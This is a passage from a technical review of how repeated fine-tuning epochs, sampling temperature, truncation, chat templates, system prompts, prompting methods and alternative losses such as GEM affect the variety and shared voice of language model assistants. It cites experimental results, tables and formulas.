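| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 71.5% | 100.0% |

Accuracy stops improving once the model has memorised the training answers. Token accuracy on those answers was close to 100 percent after 16 epochs, whether the dataset had 200 demonstrations or 3,200. This almost certainly shows memorisation, because a model that hadn't memorised which writer answered which prompt would often guess wrong where the writers differ. Too much repetition can also lower accuracy. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, peaked at 29.1 percent after 8 epochs and fell to 12.4 percent after 128.

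The finding most relevant to why assistants sound alike comes from 1,000 demonstrations that Kopiczko and colleagues kept out of training. With more epochs, the Olmo model's loss on them rose substantially while the entropy of its predictions fell. This widening gap indicates overconfidence on new prompts. They suggest that the model grows confident in its own reasoning patterns, which differ from those in the held-out answers but still solve problems.

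The plotted entropy is an average over every token in long chains of reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the model also became more certain about how to open an answer or whether to end with an offer of help. The result confirms that repetition can make a model overconfident beyond its training prompts, but leaves open whether this leads to a common voice.

### Higher scores from answers that finish

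Much of the rise in the share of problems solved at least once comes from more attempts reaching an answer. The models often hit the limit of 30,000 tokens before they finished, and unfinished attempts count as wrong. The rise can be mistaken for a gain in variety, because more varied attempts should also solve more problems. Kopiczko and colleagues break down the GPQA results for three of the runs.

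| Epochs | Answers that finish | Correct, of all answers | Correct, of those that finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 13% | 43% |
| 4 | 62% | 28% | 46% |
| 16 | 99% | 40% | 41% |

(The main results list somewhat lower overall accuracies for the same runs: 11.5, 20.2 and 34.0 percent.) Accuracy among finished answers barely changed. If the one-epoch model had finished 99 percent of its answers with the same accuracy, it would have scored 42 percent. That estimate is probably too high, because the answers it finished may have been to easier problems, but it suggests that repetition mainly taught the model to end its answers.

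All the training demonstrations shared the feature of ending properly, because Kopiczko and colleagues had removed those with incomplete reasoning. After one pass over 51,200 demonstrations, the model finished only 31 percent of its answers, and more passes over the same data raised that rate to match the demonstrations. A trait that becomes more common with each epoch is therefore not always a sign of overfitting. It may still be less common in the model's answers than in the demonstrations, so the evaluator has to compare the two frequencies.

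Another experiment suggests that models learn form more than content from repeated data. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on maths solutions by a Qwen3 teacher, using only solutions with correct final answers in some runs and only solutions with wrong ones in others. After 16 epochs on 400 demonstrations, the model trained on wrong answers scored 29.3 percent on GPQA, and the model trained on correct answers scored 23.4 percent. Their scores were within three points of each other on both AIME tests. The wrong answers may have come from harder problems, and practice on those might have made up for the errors.

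### Eight epochs on customers' data

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) studied repetition in more ordinary commercial tasks, using data from four customers of Baseten, the AI infrastructure company where they work. For each task, they trained models on 5,000 demonstrations for 1, 2, 4 or 8 epochs. With an 8-billion-parameter model, validation loss was always lowest by about two epochs and then rose until the eighth, by 40 to 120 percent on the harder tasks. But scores from a judge model held steady or improved through all eight epochs.

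The paper's summaries describe this less favourably, as no improvement in judged quality. The larger problem is that the judge is not independent of the training data, as O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge. The developers produced the demonstrations by having a model revise each answer until it passed the same evaluation that later scored the trained models. A model that copies the demonstrations more closely should therefore score well with this judge, even if it has lost every other way of answering.

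O'Neill and colleagues also tested the models on IFEval, whose instructions are unrelated to the customers' tasks. Accuracy fell with more epochs in about half the cases. The steepest fall was in a fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B trained on customer support, from 73 percent at two epochs to 34 percent at eight. The model may have begun to answer everything in the style of its support data, which would be an extreme case of a common voice. But it would also score lower if it had simply become worse at following instructions, and the researchers did not measure variety or count stylistic features.

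New demonstrations reduced validation loss where repeated ones did not. One pass over 10,000 demonstrations gave a lower loss than two passes over 5,000. New data gave the lower loss in all 12 comparisons of this kind, by 16 percent on average. About two epochs was still best with 15,000 demonstrations, so having more data did not make longer training safe.

Part of the damage from long training may come from the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. When O'Neill and colleagues kept it constant for eight epochs in a single test, validation loss was almost the same as with the usual schedule, but IFEval accuracy was 15 percent rather than 39 percent. A checkpoint saved halfway through a long run can therefore differ from the final model of a shorter run with the usual schedule, even though both have seen the data equally often.

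### Studies that measured variety by epoch

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem from Gemma-2-2B after different amounts of SFT. With longer training, the solutions had steadily fewer different final answers, fewer different sequences of calculations, and less varied embeddings. By the end, the model put most of its probability on one line of reasoning for each problem. The problems were not in the training data, so the loss of variety also occurred on new prompts.

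Some narrowing is unavoidable on problems with one right answer. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) separated the two effects better by comparing variety with accuracy as Qwen3-8B learned to play four games. In three of the games, it tested the model after 1, 6, 12 and 18 epochs, on positions from the training data and on new ones. In most cases variety fell sharply in the first few epochs, much faster than accuracy improved, and this happened on new positions too. A developer who stops after five or six epochs may therefore already have lost most of the variety that longer training would remove.

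*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning and found no consistent loss of variety. But it measured variety by the share of problems solved in at least one of up to ten attempts, which does not show whether a model writes every solution in the same tone. The comparison also does not involve SFT epochs.

Results from maths solutions and game moves may not apply to the tone of a chat assistant. None of these experiments counted how often a trait such as restating the question or closing with an offer appeared after each epoch and compared that with its frequency in the demonstrations. There is strong evidence that repetition narrows a model's answers to new prompts, but the claim that it gives assistants a common voice is still an inference.

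A model can also lose much of its variety without heavy repetition. According to Kopiczko and colleagues, Olmo 3's developers trained on their more than 2 million SFT examples for only two epochs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* still measured a 62 percent loss of variety in the Think line at that stage. The two teacher models are a more likely cause of that loss than so little repetition.

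### Why no number of epochs is safe everywhere

Pretraining results give a rough idea of how much the best number of epochs can vary. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) trained models of seven sizes, each with 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter. The test loss was lowest at about four epochs on web text and about three on code. Training for 12 epochs still gave a lower loss than training for one on web text, but a higher loss on code. In SFT, the loss often began to rise sooner, after one epoch for InstructGPT and about two in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments.

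The average loss can also mislead because it hides differences between tokens. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, continued the pretraining of language models on a small set of maths texts. They split held-out tokens by how confidently the original model had predicted them. With many repetitions, the loss on the most predictable half fell quickly and stayed near zero, while the loss on the least predictable quarter fell at first and then rose markedly. The points where writers choose between "Sure" and "Blot" belong to the unpredictable group. If SFT follows the same pattern, repetition does the most damage where writers differ, and the average loss understates it.

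Wang and colleagues tried to delay overfitting by hiding some of the predictable tokens from the model's input, and hiding more of them as training went on. In one comparison, validation loss was lowest at epoch 25 without this token dropout and at epoch 50 when they hid up to 10 percent of the eligible tokens. When they hid up to 40 percent, it was lowest after epoch 125, but accuracy on maths problems was 42.7 percent, compared with 44.3 percent without dropout. They note that the method postpones overfitting but doesn't prevent it.

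A simpler method replaces randomly chosen tokens. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) tested it on two small models trained for 32 passes on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Without replacement, validation loss rose from its lowest point by 2.83 nats in the smaller model and 2.73 in the larger. Replacement reduced these increases to 1.58 and 2.04 in single runs. Both methods give a developer more time before overfitting, but neither study measured the variety of generated text, so they provide no evidence that the methods make an assistant's writing less uniform.

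### What to log during training

Two records help show whether repetition has changed an assistant's voice. The first is the model's loss and entropy on demonstrations whose prompts it has never seen, ideally with separate averages for the opening words and other places where writers tend to differ. This set must exclude near-copies of training prompts, since memorised answers would make the model look better than it is. The second is token accuracy on a fixed sample of training answers, which shows how much the model has memorised. Kopiczko and colleagues used a sample of 200 demonstrations.

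The third record is how often each suspected trait appears in answers to new prompts, sampled at temperature 1 after every epoch. Sampling two or more answers per prompt also shows whether the model is overconfident within each prompt, repeating one style for the same prompt even though its style varies across prompts. With one answer to each of 200 prompts, a frequency of 70 percent has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a change from 70 to 73 percent could be sampling error.

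If 70 percent of the demonstrations have a trait, the records can be read as follows.

| As epochs increase | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Token accuracy nears 100%, and the trait stays at 70% on new prompts | The model has memorised its data without changing its voice |
| The trait rises from 40% to 70% on new prompts | The model is still learning the demonstrators' habits |
| The trait rises well past 70%, while loss rises and entropy falls | Repetition is amplifying the most common style |
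| The trait is already at 95% after the first epoch | The cause is probably something other than repetition |

The number of epochs can understate how often the data were repeated. A dataset merged from several sources may contain the same demonstration three times, and a developer may sample a preferred source more often than the rest. Two epochs could then mean six or more passes over some answers. The evaluator should count how many times the model was trained on each demonstration and check whether the most repeated ones share the trait.

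To confirm that repetition is the cause, a developer can train one model for eight epochs on 2,000 demonstrations and another for one epoch on 16,000 from the same pool. Both models receive the same amount of training, and each run should complete its own learning-rate schedule. Suppose 70 percent of the answers in both sets of demonstrations end with an offer of help. If the first model ends 90 percent of its answers that way and the second 71 percent, repetition accounts for nearly all of the excess. To limit the effect, the developer can then use fewer epochs or more demonstrations, collect several answers per prompt, or change the loss. With fewer epochs, the model may not learn to finish its answers, so the developer should also log the share that it finishes.

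If both models make the offer equally often, repetition is not the cause. It is also not the cause if the trait's frequency on new prompts stays level from the first epoch to the last, even if validation loss rises.

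## Checking the sampling settings and the prompt

What users read depends on the sampling settings and the prompt as well as the trained weights. The sampling settings control how the software draws each token, and a product usually adds its own text before the user's message. Either can make a model that is capable of varied writing sound uniform, and an evaluator can test both without retraining the model.

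### What temperature does to a mixture

Sampling at temperature T changes the probability q_j of each token to

q_j^(1/T) / Σ q_k^(1/T)

Sampling at temperature T multiplies the log-odds between any two tokens by 1/T. The table shows the effect on the opening word of an answer about the stained tablecloth.

| Temperature | A, "Sure" | B, "Blot" | C, "Depends" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 44% | 32% | 24% |
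| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 57% | 28% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 87% | 11% | 2% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

If a habit depends on a single token and appears in 90 percent of answers at temperature 1, it appears in 96 percent at 0.7 and 99 percent at 0.5. In the invented example of the closing offer, the rate rose from 88 percent at temperature 1 to 95 percent in the product. Lowering the temperature to 0.68 would be enough to explain this increase.

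An answer involves many choices, so small shifts in probability compound. Suppose a model makes ten independent choices and takes the common option with probability 0.6 each time. It will take the common option all ten times in 0.6 percent of answers. At a temperature of 0.7, the probability of each common choice rises only to 0.64, but the share of answers with all ten doubles to 1.2 percent, which is still rare. If each common choice has a probability of 0.9, the same temperature raises the share from 35 to 65 percent. A low temperature therefore makes an existing voice much more consistent but does little to create one from evenly balanced choices.

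### Tokens and whole answers

Software applies the temperature to one token at a time, which can have the opposite effect to applying it to whole answers. Suppose 40 percent of answers open with "Sure" and are identical, so that answer has a probability of 0.4. The other 60 percent open with "Blot" and continue in one of six equally likely ways, so each of those answers has a probability of 0.1.

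A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and then rescales them. If it is applied to whole answers, the "Sure" answer gets a weight of 0.16 and the other six get a total of 0.06, so "Sure" has a 73 percent chance of being sampled. If it is applied to the opening word, "Sure" gets 0.16 and "Blot" gets 0.36, so the chance of "Sure" is 31 percent. Greedy decoding opens with "Blot" and produces an answer with a probability of 0.1, although the "Sure" answer has a probability of 0.4.

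This matters because the rewards in preference training apply to whole answers. Suppose this training has sharpened this distribution, raising the probability of "Sure" as the opening word from 40 to 73 percent. Sampling at temperature 2 lowers that probability only to 62 percent, although the setting looks like the exact reverse of the sharpening.

### Discarding unlikely tokens

Many products also discard unlikely tokens before the draw, for example with top-p, min-p or top-k sampling. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p adds tokens from the most likely down and stops once their total probability reaches p. In the 50/30/20 mixture, A and B together hold 80 percent, so a top-p of 0.9 keeps all three options and a top-p of 0.8 removes C.

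Truncation can turn a strong habit into a universal one. If a model opens with "Sure" 91 percent of the time and with "Blot" 9 percent, a top-p of 0.9 removes "Blot", so every answer opens with "Sure". If the split is 89 and 11 percent, the same setting keeps both words and leaves their probabilities unchanged. A min-p of 0.1 has the same effect in both cases. When a trait appears in several hundred answers without exception, the truncation setting is a good thing to check first.

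### The temperature-1 test

The samples from the minimum protocol, drawn at temperature 1 without truncation, also test the sampling settings if they use the product's own template and system prompt. If the voice remains in these samples, decoding is not its main cause. In the invented example, the product's settings account for about a third of the excess over the demonstrations, measured in log-odds, and the rest comes from the model.

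Published results mostly show narrowing even at temperature 1. Kirk and colleagues measured the narrowing effect of RLHF at that temperature. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B name one flight destination at a time and found that its choices were concentrated on very few airports at both temperature 0.2 and temperature 1.0.

Outsiders can't always run the test. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the APIs for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 don't let users change the temperature while thinking mode is on, so an outsider testing those models in that mode has to ask the developer for samples. Some models also produce incoherent text at temperature 1, so the evaluator should still exclude incoherent answers. In one comparison in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) sampled a Llama model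 fine-tuned on Alpaca at 0.5 to reduce degenerate output.

### Why a higher temperature restores little

Low temperatures narrow a model's answers and temperatures above 1 widen them, but a modest increase does little to weaken a strong habit. At a temperature of 1.5, the invented assistant would still end 79 percent of its answers with an offer, down from 88 percent. Lowering that share to the demonstrators' 55 percent would take a temperature of about 10, at which the model would produce gibberish.

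Gibberish appears because a vocabulary contains far more unsuitable tokens than suitable ones. For example, a model might give 95 percent probability to the most likely next word, 4 percent split equally among ten sensible alternatives, and 1 percent spread over ten thousand tokens that make no sense there.

| Temperature | Favourite | Ten sensible alternatives | Ten thousand unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
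| 1 | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 83% | 9% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 44% | 11% | 45% |

Min-p sampling at 0.1 would remove the nonsense here, but it would also remove all ten alternatives. Even at temperature 2, each would be only 6 percent as likely as the favourite, which is below the 10 percent cutoff. This is one way the combination that Jiang and colleagues tried could fail to add variety.

Verine and colleagues tested how temperature affects precision and recall separately. Precision is the share of a model's output that is plausible, and recall is the share of plausible answers that the model covers. For programming problems, they measured precision as the share solved in one attempt and recall as the increase in that share with 100 attempts. For stories, they compared the models' output with a reference set from WritingPrompts.

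Lowering the temperature always reduced recall and usually raised precision. Raising it improved recall little or not at all on either task before recall began to fall. On a simpler task, writing multiplication sums, recall rose at first, then dropped to zero. The table gives their explanation. They estimate that at a typical point in a program, about 0.03 percent of the vocabulary holds 90 percent of the probability. In stories the figure is about 4 percent, so the vast majority of tokens are unlikely there too.

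They conclude that temperature works well as a control only if training has already given the model wide coverage, and they propose a different loss to provide that coverage. They measured which stories and programs a model can produce, not its tone, but the calculation for the closing offer supports the same conclusion.

Any sampling cutoff must either admit some invalid tokens or exclude some valid ones, because models don't rank all the valid tokens first. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) forced a model to continue with each of many candidate tokens, let it complete the text greedily, and had a judge model decide whether the result was valid. Valid and invalid tokens were mixed together far down the ranking. Losses multiply over the course of an answer, so a cutoff that keeps 90 percent of the valid continuations at each of 20 points keeps only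 12 percent of the valid answers. Larger models ranked tokens only slightly better. The validity labels depend on the judge and on one greedy completion per candidate, though Banayeeanzade and colleagues report similar results with sampled completions.

Other studies find that variety rises steadily with temperature, which seems to contradict Verine and colleagues. But average embedding distance, a measure of variety, also rises when answers become incoherent. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Peeperkorn and colleagues in which higher temperature was weakly related to how novel people found the text and more strongly related to incoherence.

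### Chat templates

The markers that a chat template puts around each message can narrow answers more than the temperature setting does. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five small assistant models the same requests with and without their templates. The nine tasks included explaining things, finishing stories and recommending books. For six tasks they sampled ten answers to each of 512 prompts, and for the other three they sampled 1,024 answers per task, all at temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

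The plain request produced more varied answers in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The table averages the embedding distance over the six tasks with 512 prompts.

| Model | With template | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.25 | 0.34 |

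The Tulu checkpoint had been through SFT but not preference training, so preference training isn't necessary for the effect. Raising the temperature increased variety in both formats, but much less with the template.

Yun and colleagues also tried two other formats. One kept the template's layout but replaced the markers with meaningless ones, and the other just labelled the turns "user" and "assistant". Both gave somewhat more variety than the real template and less than the plain request. Next-token probabilities were also more concentrated with the template, especially early in the answer.

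The mixture result from the beginning explains how a template can have this effect. The text before an answer is evidence about who is writing, just as the answer's opening words are. During SFT, every demonstration follows the same markers, which rarely occur in ordinary text. The model should therefore continue almost exclusively as its demonstrators would when it sees those markers, but after a plain request without them, it may also continue as some other writer from its pretraining data would.

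Suppose the demonstrators end 57 percent of their answers with an offer of help, and other writers end 2 percent of theirs that way. A model that reproduces the demonstrators perfectly after the template makes the offer 57 percent of the time. If the same model gives the demonstrators a weight of 60 percent and other writers 40 percent after a plain request, it makes the offer 35 percent of the time. The two formats can therefore differ even if SFT lost no variety, so the evaluator still has to compare the templated answers with the demonstrations.

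Some of the extra variety may also come from bad answers, since Yun and colleagues measured variety without setting a quality threshold. To assess quality, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same demonstrations in different formats. The table shows its average variety on the six tasks and its accuracy on school maths (GSM8K) and on instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval).

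| Format in training | Format in use | Variety | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 0.42 | 39% | 31% |
| Template | Plain | 0.52 | 24% | 16% |
| Plain | Plain | 0.51 | 44% | 31% |

Dropping the template from a model trained with it increased variety but made the model much worse at both tests. Training without markers kept nearly all of the variety without lowering accuracy on either test. This result is promising, but it comes from a single small model and was uneven. On two of the three story datasets, the model trained without markers was almost as narrow as the one with the template, perhaps because it had learnt to treat the plain request as a cue. Rotating between chat templates at the time of use didn't help, since all of them marked the speakers' roles.

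### System prompts

A system prompt also comes before every answer, and it can select a voice in the same way. A company that tells its assistant to be warm and use short paragraphs is applying a house style after training, whatever the demonstrations looked like. Even a bland system prompt can cue a voice if it also preceded the demonstrations in training.

The experiment by Yun and colleagues can't separate this effect from that of the markers. Qwen's template included a system prompt that introduced the model by name as a helpful assistant, and the plain request removed this prompt along with the rest of the template. Qwen had the largest relative gain in variety of the five models, but Mistral, whose template had no system prompt, gained almost as much.

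An evaluator can separate the effects of the system prompt and the template by first removing only the system prompt, keeping the temperature at 1 throughout. If the share of answers that end with an offer falls from 88 to 60 percent, the system prompt is responsible for most of the excess over the share in the demonstrations. Each answer should come from a new conversation, because an assistant's earlier answers are another cue to continue in the same voice.

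People can also ask for variety in a system prompt or a request. When Yun and colleagues added an instruction to be creative to the templated requests, a small Llama model's variety on one set of short stories rose only from 0.20 to 0.23, still well below the 0.38 from the plain request. Travel recommendations became more varied than with the plain request, but book recommendations became less varied than they were without the instruction. The rewordings in the re-examination of the hivemind study also had mixed results.

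### Asking for several answers at once

A more specific request works better. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask a model for several answers in one reply, each with its probability, instead of sampling one answer many times. They typically request five answers drawn at random from the full distribution, but in another version they request answers with probabilities below 0.10. When asked directly for a joke about cars five times, a model told the same one about a flat tyre each time, but with verbalized sampling it told five different jokes.

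On poems, stories and jokes, the method raised embedding-based variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. People also noticed the difference when they rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Their average ratings are below.

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

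For jokes, almost all of the gain came from asking for a list, not from the probabilities. A model that writes five answers in one reply has the first four in its context when it writes the fifth, so it can avoid repeating them.

The loss in quality varied by model. The next table gives scores for variety, then quality, on the poem task, both out of 100. A Claude model judged quality.

| Model | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
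|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 / 68.6 | 10.6 / 65.6 | 15.2 / 63.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 10.2 / 61.4 | 21.4 / 60.6 | 22.4 / 61.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 / 65.6 | 22.2 / 66.4 | 28.2 / 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.4 / 48.7 | 24.2 / 41.5 | 28.0 / 41.5 |

Claude and Gemini wrote far more varied poems of almost the same quality, while the quality of GPT-4.1's and Llama's poems fell by 5 to 7 points. In a version with requests for further batches of answers over several turns, GPT-4.1's quality did not fall and Llama's fell less.

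Later tests confirm that asking for several answers helps, but they cast doubt on whether also asking for probabilities does. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all possible answers, and sometimes worse. With GPT-4o and a limit of 50 answers, a plain request covered 90 percent of the known answers to simple questions, while a version with probabilities covered 84 percent. Geng and colleagues also found that plain lists often did better than verbalized sampling. They suggest this is because they tuned the length of the lists and generated up to 512 answers per prompt, many more than earlier studies.

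The paper's own method, Gacha Decoding, has the model list the decisions that shape an answer, such as a story's setting and narrator, and the options for each. A random number generator picks among the options, and each pick affects the options for the next decision. On everyday open-ended requests to Claude Opus 4.8, about 55 answers produced this way were as varied as 256 from plain lists, counting only answers with at least 95 percent of the average quality of direct answers. The method still added variety with greedy decoding, where the model itself makes no random choices.

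### The taste for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also propose a reason why preference training narrows a model. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so judges may prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. They write the reward for an answer y as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p_base(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, p_base is its probability under the base model, which serves as a measure of typicality, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the RLHF objective gives the optimum

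p_final(y) ∝ p_base(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally useful answers, the effect is the same as sampling whole answers at a temperature of 1/γ. Any positive α makes common answers more common, even if the reward model predicts judges' preferences perfectly.

The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness rating in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

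The amount of narrowing this would cause is much less certain. With β at 0.05, an α of 0.57 makes γ 12.4, which is like sampling at a temperature of 0.08. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues say they fitted log-probabilities per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If they averaged over tokens, the equivalent α for a 100-token answer is 0.0057, which makes γ 1.11 and the temperature 0.90. The bias could therefore make an assistant nearly deterministic or barely change it. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, and a clearer answer may be more predictable and more useful.

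The paper's own results also limit how much of the lost variety this bias can explain. In the Tulu 3 family, the variety of directly requested poems fell from 45.4 percent in the base model to 20.8 percent after SFT and 10.8 percent after DPO. About 70 percent of the loss therefore occurred before any training on preference data, although judges' tastes may also have influenced the demonstrations.

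*Is the Judge Its Twin?* reports that assistant training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes its preferences as a judge. Many pipelines now use models as judges, so if this training did make them favor predictable text, it might strengthen the bias.

### What recovery by prompting implies

After DPO, verbalized sampling kept the variety of Tulu's poems at around 30 percent, about two thirds of the base model's level, while direct requests kept about a quarter of that level. The model could therefore still write more varied poems after training, but it no longer did so by default. This doesn't rule out training as a cause, since the default is itself a result of training. But a developer can recover some variety without new demonstrations.

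Prompting alone may not recover all of the lost variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) replaced some layers of assistant models with the corresponding layers from before assistant training. The replacement increased variety even when the prompt already used verbalized sampling.

A model's ability to predict what people would say also differs from its tendency to say those things itself. *CogGym* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with people in psychological experiments. On text tasks, the median divergence from the human distribution of answers was 0.11 when the model stated a distribution and 0.29 when the researchers built one from ten separate runs. Ten runs give only a rough distribution, which probably exaggerates the gap. *CogGym* also cautions that the stated distribution measures the model's prediction about people, while the separate runs measure the variability of its own output.

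Variety in content also doesn't guarantee variety in voice. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues had models play members of the public in conversations about donating to charity, verbalized sampling brought the amounts donated closer to those of real people, but the simulated people still wrote more complex sentences than real people did. An evaluator using the method should therefore count the suspected traits in each answer on the list. If five jokes are all different but have the same cheerful introduction, the prompt has restored variety in ideas but not in voice.

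## Changing the loss to keep variety

Prompting doesn't change the trained weights. A developer who can repeat the SFT run can also replace cross-entropy with a loss that preserves more of what the model could already write. Several such losses make answers more varied, but it is much less clear that they make a model write more like its demonstrators.

### How GEM moves probability

Li and colleagues designed GEM (Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization) to address their two objections to cross-entropy, which are that it penalises every alternative and has no stopping point. In its simplest form, if the demonstrated token does not yet have the highest score, GEM lowers the highest-scoring token's score and raises the demonstrated token's score by the same amount. It leaves all other scores alone and stops once the demonstrated token leads.

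In the earlier example, four tokens had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the demonstrator used the third. With a step size of 1, one update of this kind changes them to 0.13, 0.28, 0.50 and 0.09. The third token now has the highest probability, so repeating the demonstration has no further effect. Cross-entropy raised the same token's probability to 0.84 in five updates, and more updates would have raised it further.

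The version for real training is softer. It has a setting β between 0 and 1, unrelated to the penalty strength β in preference training, and it starts from a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities:

s_j = q_j^(1/β) / Σ q_k^(1/β)

These are the probabilities one would get by sampling the model at a temperature of β. For a demonstrated token t, the loss is

L = −log q_t + Σ s_j log q_j

The training code treats the s values as constants when it computes the gradient. The derivative with respect to a token's score is then s_j − 1 for the demonstrated token and s_j for every other token. Cross-entropy has the same derivative with q_j in place of s_j, so the two losses have the same gradient when β is 1. As β approaches 0, s puts all the weight on the favourite token, which gives the simple version above.

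Li and colleagues use a β of 0.7. With this value, five updates in the example raise the third token's probability to 0.45, 0.61, 0.69, 0.74 and 0.77. The increase under GEM is slightly faster than under cross-entropy at first and slows once the token is ahead of the others, but doesn't stop.

GEM protects unlikely tokens most. Suppose the demonstrated token has a probability of 0.9, a second token 0.099 and a third 0.001. GEM pushes the third token's score down about 17 times less than cross-entropy does. A rare continuation that the base model learnt in pretraining can therefore survive many demonstrations that never use it.

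### An optimum flatter than the data

With many demonstrations, GEM's average update is zero when s equals p, the demonstrators' distribution. This happens when

q(y) ∝ p(y)^β

At a β of 0.7, this gives the flattened 45/31/24 split mentioned earlier for the tablecloth writers. The model's entropy is then 1.06 nats, just above its loss of 1.04 on new demonstrations, so it is slightly underconfident, whereas repeated data can make a model overconfident. A habit that depends on one token and appears in 90 percent of demonstrations would appear in 82 percent of the model's answers, and a slip that appears in 2 percent of demonstrations would appear in 6 percent of answers.

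This flattening brings a model closer to its demonstrators only if something else has sharpened it. If training has multiplied the log-odds by 1.43, a β of 0.7 cancels the error. The overconfident model in the earlier table of 100 prompts had log-odds four times too large, so the same β would cut its use of style A only from 97 to about 91 percent.

Sampling settings can sharpen the output too. At a temperature of 0.7, a model at GEM's optimum returns exactly 50/30/20, whereas a perfect cross-entropy model returns 57/28/15. GEM therefore suits a product that must run at a low temperature for other reasons.

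The optimum gives zero probability to voices that the demonstrators lack, because zero raised to any power is still zero. If a prompt has only one demonstrated answer, the optimum gives that answer a probability of 1, as with cross-entropy. Any variety beyond the demonstrations comes from the base model and remains because training stops before the model reaches the optimum.

### Cross-entropy at another temperature

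Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM is less exotic than its name suggests. They take the ordinary loss on the sharpened probabilities and multiply it by β:

L = −β log s_t

Its derivative with respect to each score is s_j, minus 1 for the demonstrated token, exactly as for GEM. A developer can therefore get the same training by dividing the model's scores by 0.7 before the usual loss and multiplying the result by 0.7. (Li and colleagues' experiments used a close variant that also weights each term by a nearly constant factor.)

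At the optimum, GEM does nothing that a higher sampling temperature could not, since a perfect cross-entropy model sampled at temperature 1.43 gives the same answers. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue, however, that SFT is too short and noisy to reach the optimum, so the two methods end with different weights. Li and colleagues add that a high temperature raises the probability of nonsensical tokens, whereas GEM mainly avoids lowering the probability of sensible ones.

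Both replies are plausible, and a developer can easily test them by sampling an existing cross-entropy model at temperature 1.43. If its answers are as varied and as good as those of a GEM model at temperature 1, the new loss has added nothing.

### The results for Llama

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 prompts with answers by models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. The model's average entropy on held-out text was 0.42 after training with cross-entropy and 0.76 after training with GEM.

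They then generated 200 answers to each programming problem in HumanEval. The chance that at least one of 100 answers passes the tests was 75.5 percent with cross-entropy and 82.5 percent with GEM. Single answers were correct about as often with either loss, 32.7 percent of the time with cross-entropy and 32.6 percent with GEM. In conversation, a single answer beat GPT-4's 24.5 percent of the time with cross-entropy and 24.9 percent with GEM. The best of 32 answers won 47.3 percent of the time with cross-entropy and 50.4 percent with GEM. The chat result is weaker evidence than the programming result because the same reward model chose the best answer and compared it with GPT-4's.

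The programming result depends on the sampling temperature, which was 0.6 for both models. At that temperature, ideal models would split their answers to the tablecloth prompt 61/26/13 under cross-entropy and 53/29/18 under GEM. Raising the ideal cross-entropy model's temperature to 0.86 would remove the difference. Real models are not ideal, but a fair comparison would use the best temperature for each loss.

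Direct measurements of variety show a smaller problem than one might expect. Li and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of 100 questions and measured how much the wording varied as 100 minus Self-BLEU.

| Model | Variety in wording | Variety in embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, with five examples in the prompt | 73.6 | 14.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 71.1 | 13.9 |
| GEM | 75.4 | 15.4 |

Cross-entropy reduced variety only slightly here, and GEM produced more varied answers than the base model. Li and colleagues suggest that the five examples made the base model's answers slightly less varied. The table does not show how varied the UltraFeedback answers were, so GEM may have matched their variety more closely or exceeded it.

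### Focal loss, λ-PR and TOFU

GEM mainly protects what the model knew before SFT. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that cross-entropy also neglects rare patterns within the demonstrations, and for this they turn to focal loss, which comes from computer vision. It gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts well:

L = −(1 − q_t)^γ log q_t

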